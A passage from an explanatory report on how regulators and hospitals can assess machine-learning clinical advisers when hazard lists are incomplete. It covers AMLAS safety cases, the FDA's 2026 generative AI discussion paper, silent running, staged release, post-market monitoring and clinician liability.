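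Mascia and colleagues judged whether a scenario was realistic by comparing it with the most similar of 1,993 real reports that HaGen had not been given. On average, the factors listed in the scenario and the report overlapped by less than half. The researchers acknowledge that a scenario unlike any past report may still be plausible, but their measure can't distinguish a real new hazard from nonsense. The reports are also voluntary and come mostly from people who survived, so they under-represent the worst accidents. HaGen may help analysts consider new combinations of familiar causes, but these results don't show that it finds unfamiliar causes.

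### Does AI help narrow the search?

Even a good list of suggestions from an AI could make the final analysis worse if it discourages engineers from looking further. Siddique calls this effect the "competence shadow" and gives four reasons for it. Engineers think within the AI's categories, spend most of their time checking its suggestions, doubt hazards it did not mention, and get less time from managers who have seen how quickly it works.

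He illustrates the effect with a model in which an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, the share found is:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.68

The 0.35 is the share that the AI missed, and the four numbers in brackets represent the four effects. Together they leave the engineer with only about a tenth of their usual ability to find those hazards. Other ways of working give better results:

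| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| The AI makes a list and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the AI handles only the paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| An engineer makes a list, then the AI suggests additions | 90% |

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations rather than measuring them, so the percentages are not evidence that AI help makes hazard analysis worse. Some of the assumptions also seem pessimistic. An engineer who spends 30% of the time searching would probably find more than 30% of what a full search would reveal, because engineers tend to find the easiest hazards first. Comparing three engineers with one is also not a fair test of the AI.

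The argument is still plausible, because similar effects occur elsewhere. Some skilled mammogram readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer marks. Having engineers make their own list first is an easy precaution, though a similar step had mixed results with veterinary radiologists.

In the model, with Siddique's figures for the engineer and the AI, reviewing the AI's list is better than working alone only if the engineer keeps at least two-thirds of their usual ability to find what the AI missed. Researchers could measure how much of that ability engineers keep by testing them on an older system whose accidents have since revealed many of its hazards. They would show the AI's list to only one of two groups of engineers before the work starts, then compare how many of the hazards missing from that list each group found.

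## What can approval rest on when the hazard list is incomplete?

A regulator can approve a machine learning adviser without a complete list of hazards if other evidence supports the decision. The main kinds of evidence are a reasoned safety case, an examination of the model, trials of clinicians working with the adviser, and monitoring once hospitals use it. Each leaves gaps, and most provide little information about errors that staff accept without noticing. In August 2026 the FDA asked whether it should assess generative AI devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for monitoring afterwards.

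| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Each claim has a reason and evidence behind it | Hazards and assumptions that nobody challenged |
| Examination of the model | Performance on a known sample of tasks | Cases unlike the sample, and the effect on users |
| Silent running | Performance on a hospital's current patients | How staff respond to the advice |
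| Trial of person and adviser | Whether decisions improve on average | Rare harms |
| Staged release and monitoring | Problems that become visible in ordinary use | Errors that staff accept unnoticed |
| Update plan | New versions pass tests agreed in advance | Whether staff can catch the new version's errors |

### A safety case built with AMLAS

A safety case can admit that its hazard list is incomplete. The maker can claim, for instance, that unlisted failures will be rare and that staff will catch most of them, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence. AMLAS, which Festor, Jia and colleagues applied to the AI Clinician, is a method for building such an argument around a learned model. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages:

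1. Scoping: developers describe the system and its setting, and decide how much of each safety requirement the model itself must meet.
2. Model requirements: they turn that share into measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of serious overdose recommendations, including when a laboratory result is missing.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain, and keep separate sets for training, internal testing and final verification.
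4. Learning: they train the model and record their choices and reasons.
5. Verification: testers check the model against its requirements, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: the team tests the model as part of the whole system and plans how to detect wrong outputs in use.

AMLAS starts from hazards that engineers have already identified for the whole system, so it does not help them find a missing one.

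The claim that the clinician will catch errors enters at the scoping stage, before anyone has trained a model. Suppose a hospital wants staff to act on a serious overdose recommendation no more than once in 10,000 decisions. The more errors the developers expect staff to catch, the more errors they can allow the model to make, and the fewer test cases they need:

| Share of errors staff are assumed to miss | Highest error rate allowed for the model | Failure-free test cases for 95% confidence |
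|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 35% | 1 in 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 100% (no credit) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

If the developers assume that staff miss 10% but staff actually miss 35%, the team can complete every later stage correctly and still produce a model that makes 3.5 times as many errors as it should.

The claim comes up again at the deployment stage, when testers first have both the finished model and its users. The evidence should then cover each of the five conditions for an override. For a dose adviser, the maker could submit:

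- the share of the model's own errors that nurses caught in a trial, separately for routine and hard cases;
- a list of what nurses can see at the bedside that the software cannot;
- the time nurses spend on each recommendation during a busy shift;
- how well they choose doses without the adviser;
- records of any delay or criticism that followed a refusal.

A warning in the manual that the clinician remains responsible supports none of these points.

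The people who write a safety case can also convince themselves too easily. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A maker who assumes that clinicians check everything could make the same mistake. A reviewer should therefore ask what result would have disproved the claim, and whether anyone looked for it.

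### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper on devices that produce new content such as text or images. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

The FDA's discussion paper places each function on two axes. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the first is what the function does and how independently it does it, and the second is how severe the harm could be if a user relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes four steps on the first axis in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026): information that doesn't direct the user, information that directs action,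 action under a clinician's supervision, and autonomous action. Among the paper's examples that Innolitics reports, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, though both only give information.

The second axis gives no credit for the user's ability to override the system, because it assumes that the user relies on the wrong output. That ability counts mainly on the first axis, where supervised action ranks below autonomous action. The FDA would also adjust for who receives the advice. The same output may be riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist, and information that users cannot check may carry significant risk even if it doesn't tell them what to do. Adjusting for the user is more realistic than giving equal credit to everyone who can override the system.

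The paper also addresses part of the chatbot problem. Innolitics explains that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, and that the FDA would consider where a long conversation could realistically lead, since a chat that begins with general information may end with an instruction.

But makers could not use the grid to plan their tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions are devices, how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or how much evidence each part of the grid requires.

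### Can a regulator examine a model like a doctor?

The FDA notes in its discussion paper that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter" (quoted in Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*). It is therefore considering a competency assessment for generative devices, based on the premise that nobody can list every situation.

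The assessment would begin with benchmarks, which are reusable tests of the finished product, including its prompts, filters and screen. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication. Two test whether performance is consistent across changes in wording and across patient groups. The last applies to systems that carry out tasks on their own.

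Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods: tests on past patients' data, silent running, conversations with actors playing patients, expert review of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

Passing an examination is good evidence of a doctor's ability, even though the examination covers only a small sample of medicine. A student who can calculate doses for 40 drugs can usually do it for another, and medical schools have long seen how examination results relate to later practice. New doctors then work under supervision for years.

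A model's pass is harder to interpret because the model may have seen the questions during training, a problem that the FDA's paper acknowledges. Its success may also depend on the form of the question. When Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", the accuracy of six language models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The change makes questions harder for people too, and newer models may do better, but a drop of 38 points suggests that the model partly relied on familiar patterns to get its original score.

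A model's blind spot also affects more patients than the same blind spot in a doctor. A doctor who misunderstands a rare disease harms only their own patients, and a colleague may notice. Every copy of a model has the same blind spot, so a second hospital using the product would repeat the mistake.

A model can also do well when tested alone and still fail to help its users. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the three language models tested identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a comparison group using whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important details, and some overlooked good suggestions. A benchmark of the model alone would not have revealed this problem, though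 the models were from 2024 and clinicians would probably ask better questions.

The comparison with doctors still has some force, because nobody lists every mistake a doctor might make before granting a licence. A regulator can also examine a model much more thoroughly than it can examine a person, by testing thousands of cases, wording the same case 20 ways, and repeating all the tests after every update. Several of the FDA's ten elements address the weaknesses described above.

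The comparison with a trainee doctor seems weakest on supervision. A senior doctor expects a trainee to make mistakes and usually understands the work better. An advisory system that has passed its examination starts with a reputation for being right, and the nurse who supervises it may be less able than the system to judge most cases.

The pass mark also matters. One possible comparator in the paper is the median clinician. If an advisory system only matched the median and every doctor followed it, patients of the better doctors would receive worse decisions than before.

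### Less evidence before approval, more afterwards

The FDA is also considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics, which proposed this trade at an FDA meeting in 2024, argues that a study before approval tests one version on one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted and companies can pay for it from sales. The point about unpredicted failures is strong when the hazard list is incomplete. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has similarly noted that past data and fixed benchmarks can give a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

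The argument depends on how quickly monitoring finds a problem. Suppose ten hospitals each receive 200 dose recommendations a day, and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, or two a day in total, instead of the one in 10,000 that the maker expected. If independent clinicians review a random 1% of recommendations, they will see a seriously wrong one about every 50 days. In that time the adviser will have made about 100 serious errors, and staff who miss 35% of them will have acted on 35. Finding one error in the 1,000 cases reviewed would not prove that the rate is higher than expected, because even at the expected rate there is about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

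Drug regulation shows the risk of relying on evidence that companies promise to collect later. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets some drugs onto the market on early evidence, and companies must confirm the benefit in further trials. Some trials ran years late, and in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a trial be under way before approval. A similar condition for advisory systems would require monitoring to be working and staffed, with set results that trigger withdrawal, before the first patient is exposed.

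The FDA may not be able to adopt the wider scheme on its own, because the Mondaq analysis concludes that the scheme would almost certainly require statutory changes.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, care providers and device companies. The AMA, which represents American doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include manufacturers, model developers and health systems, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device. It warns that a badly calibrated scheme could delay useful products.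 It also asks the agency to make clinician oversight and practical feasibility central, drawing on providers' experience of using AI in complicated clinical work. That request could support trials in which clinicians use the adviser, although these would add to the cost that companies want to reduce.

The FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance since comments closed on 19 October. Rick Abramson, who directs its digital health centre, had earlier said the goal was "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at an industry conference in October, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and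 its main guidance years later.

In the meantime, the FDA decides case by case. In December 2025 it cleared a product from UpDoc. Innolitics explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment. The clearance rests largely on the protocol's limits on the advice, so the FDA did not have to decide how far to trust a language model's own medical judgment.

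### Silent running, team trials and staged release

In silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, the adviser receives data from current patients but staff do not see its advice. This can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss. At a children's hospital, Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) silently ran a model designed to identify blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images. Its accuracy fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these changes, accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. The trial revealed the problem without anyone having to list a change of image format as a hazard beforehand, and no patient was treated on the model's advice while it was failing.

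Silent running, in which staff do not see the system's advice, cannot show whether they would have caught its errors. It also does not establish which dose was right when the system and the doctor disagree, because the patient receives only the doctor's dose.

A trial of the person and adviser together deals with the first problem. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA, in its paper, accepts that the human-AI team may be the right thing to test and asks whether to compare it with the care patients would otherwise receive, such as a delayed specialist review or no treatment. Researchers may need to assign whole wards, rather than individual patients, to use the adviser or work without it, because a doctor who learns something from the advice might apply it to patients in the comparison group.

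Even a large trial may miss rare harms. The generalist in the earlier invented example makes 5 harmful decisions per 10,000 alone and 3.5 with the adviser. A trial would need about 300,000 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital that makes 200 such decisions a day would need more than eight years to reach the total of 600,000. Makers therefore need both a trial in real care to measure common outcomes and a simulation with known errors to measure how many of those errors staff catch.

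Hospitals can limit the remaining risk by starting with one ward and expanding in steps. If the adviser completes n independent cases without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n. If the next step covers ten times as many cases, it could include about 30 serious failures, whether n was 300 or 30,000. A step that covers twice as many could include about six. Small steps are safer, provided that reviewers have time to find the failures from one step before the next begins. The hospital should also decide in advance what would stop the expansion, since staff who have come to depend on the adviser may find reasons to keep it.

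### Errors that monitoring would miss

The discussion paper describes three ways to monitor a device on the market: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for changes in the data or in performance. The FDA had already asked for advice on such monitoring in September 2025, including how to track the interaction between people and AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

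Most of the usual signals depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Suppose the adviser recommends a dose 40% too high, and the nurse accepts it without noticing:

| Signal | What the hospital would see |
|---|---|
| Overrides | The case counts as agreement |
| Incident reports | Nobody files one |
| Patient outcomes | The patient gets worse, and staff may blame the disease |
| Changes in the data | Nothing, if the patient is typical |
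| Repeated benchmarks | Nothing, unless they include this kind of case |
| Review of accepted cases | The error, if the record contains enough information and the reviewer recognises it |

A falling override rate could mean that the advice has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. Outcomes can also make good advice look wrong. If staff respond to a correct warning and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the warning looks like a false alarm.

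Hospital records also become less useful for finding errors once doctors follow the advisory system's recommendations. Doses recorded before the system is introduced are the doctors' own, so comparing them with its recommendations shows where the two differ. Afterwards, many recorded doses are ones the system recommended, so agreement rises even if the advice is bad. A model retrained on those records can learn to repeat its own mistakes.

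One remedy is to withhold the system's advice in a small random share of the cases that clinicians can safely handle alone. These cases show how patients fare without the advice and whether clinicians have kept their skills. If the advice is proven to help patients, some will lose that benefit, so an ethics committee would have to decide how many such cases are justified.

Another method comes from airport security. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the fake weapon. A hospital could similarly plant wrong recommendations and measure how many of them staff reject. It would have to reveal each one before anyone could act on it, which is easier when a nurse confirms the dose on a screen than when they set a separate pump by hand. As in a trial, the planted errors would need to resemble the adviser's real ones.

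The FDA asks whether a second AI system could do some of the monitoring. It could read every case, which people cannot. But if it was trained on similar data, it may make the same mistakes as the adviser, so the hospital would still need clinicians to check a sample of the cases it passed.

### Updates agreed in advance

A machine learning adviser that is never updated will gradually fall behind medical practice, but each update makes the evidence gathered on the earlier version less applicable. American law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application. Covington notes that such plans appeared as early as 2020,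 before Congress formally authorised them.

For a dose adviser, the plan might allow retraining every six months on data from new patients at the same hospitals. The new version would have to match the old one on a fixed set of cases and do no worse for any listed group of patients. Extending the adviser to children or another drug would need a new application.

Tests of the model alone can miss a danger in updates. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed that a more accurate update can make the person and the AI perform worse together, because people learn where the old version fails. Suppose the old version makes 10 errors per 1,000 cases, nearly all in dialysis patients. Staff know this and catch 9. The new version makes 6 errors, but they occur in patients for whom staff have learned to trust the system, and staff catch 2. Errors that reach patients rise from 1 to 4 per 1,000, although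 the update passed every accuracy test. An update plan should therefore also specify when the maker must remeasure how many errors users catch.

Device makers may not control every update, because an advisory system may use a language model that another company can change without their involvement. According to Covington, the FDA asks in its paper what contracts and technical controls could detect such changes. The agency also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information, which device makers could then cite with permission. This information would not show that the finished device is safe. A device maker could instead require its supplier to keep an unchanged version of the model available until the maker has tested the next one.

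### Who is responsible for accepted advice?

If a clinician accepts wrong advice and a patient is harmed, the clinician may carry most of the blame. Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI, absorbing liability that might otherwise fall on the maker or the hospital. The usual arrangement reduces the clinician's role to a quick check on the system's recommendation, but the law still treats the decision as theirs. They may not understand much about how the system reached its recommendation, and may have little practical control over it.

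Existing American law can strengthen this effect. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. The law may also encourage doctors to accept advice. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to judge doctors in invented malpractice cases. Doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to provide standard care, but rejecting its advice to provide unusual care gave no similar protection.

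Some argue that professional judgment must remain with the clinician. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests and specialists' opinions that they cannot fully check, and courts generally expect them to act reasonably, not to detect every error. Clinicians can also examine patients and learn what they want. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, took this position in 2024, stating that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. If all the liability moved to the maker, clinicians might have less reason to check the AI's recommendations.

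This reply is convincing when the clinician has the time and information to form an independent view, but much weaker when the maker markets the advisory system as finding things that clinicians miss. Nobody can reasonably blame a doctor for missing an error that no competent doctor could have noticed. The comparison with laboratory tests also supports the other side, because laboratories must show that their tests are accurate and doctors do not have to repeat them.

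The two positions divide the burden of producing evidence differently. If clinicians remain responsible, they need to know in which cases the adviser tends to be wrong and how often people like them catch its errors. Usually only the maker can supply this information, and the hospital must show that clinicians have time to check the advice. If the maker is responsible, it must show how well the adviser works when real staff use it, including the wrong advice they accept, and it will need hospitals' data to show this.

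New European product liability rules are moving some of the burden to makers. The rules expressly cover software, and member states must apply them to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is at least likely and technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult for the patient to prove. A maker with no data on how clinicians use its advisory system would find that presumption hard to rebut.

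A workable rule would require anyone who cites human checks as a reason to consider an advisory system safe to provide evidence that those checks work. If a maker obtains a lower safety class because a second nurse recalculates each dose, it should have to show how many of the system's errors that nurse catches. If the hospital later drops the second check to save time, it should have to show that the system is still safe without it.
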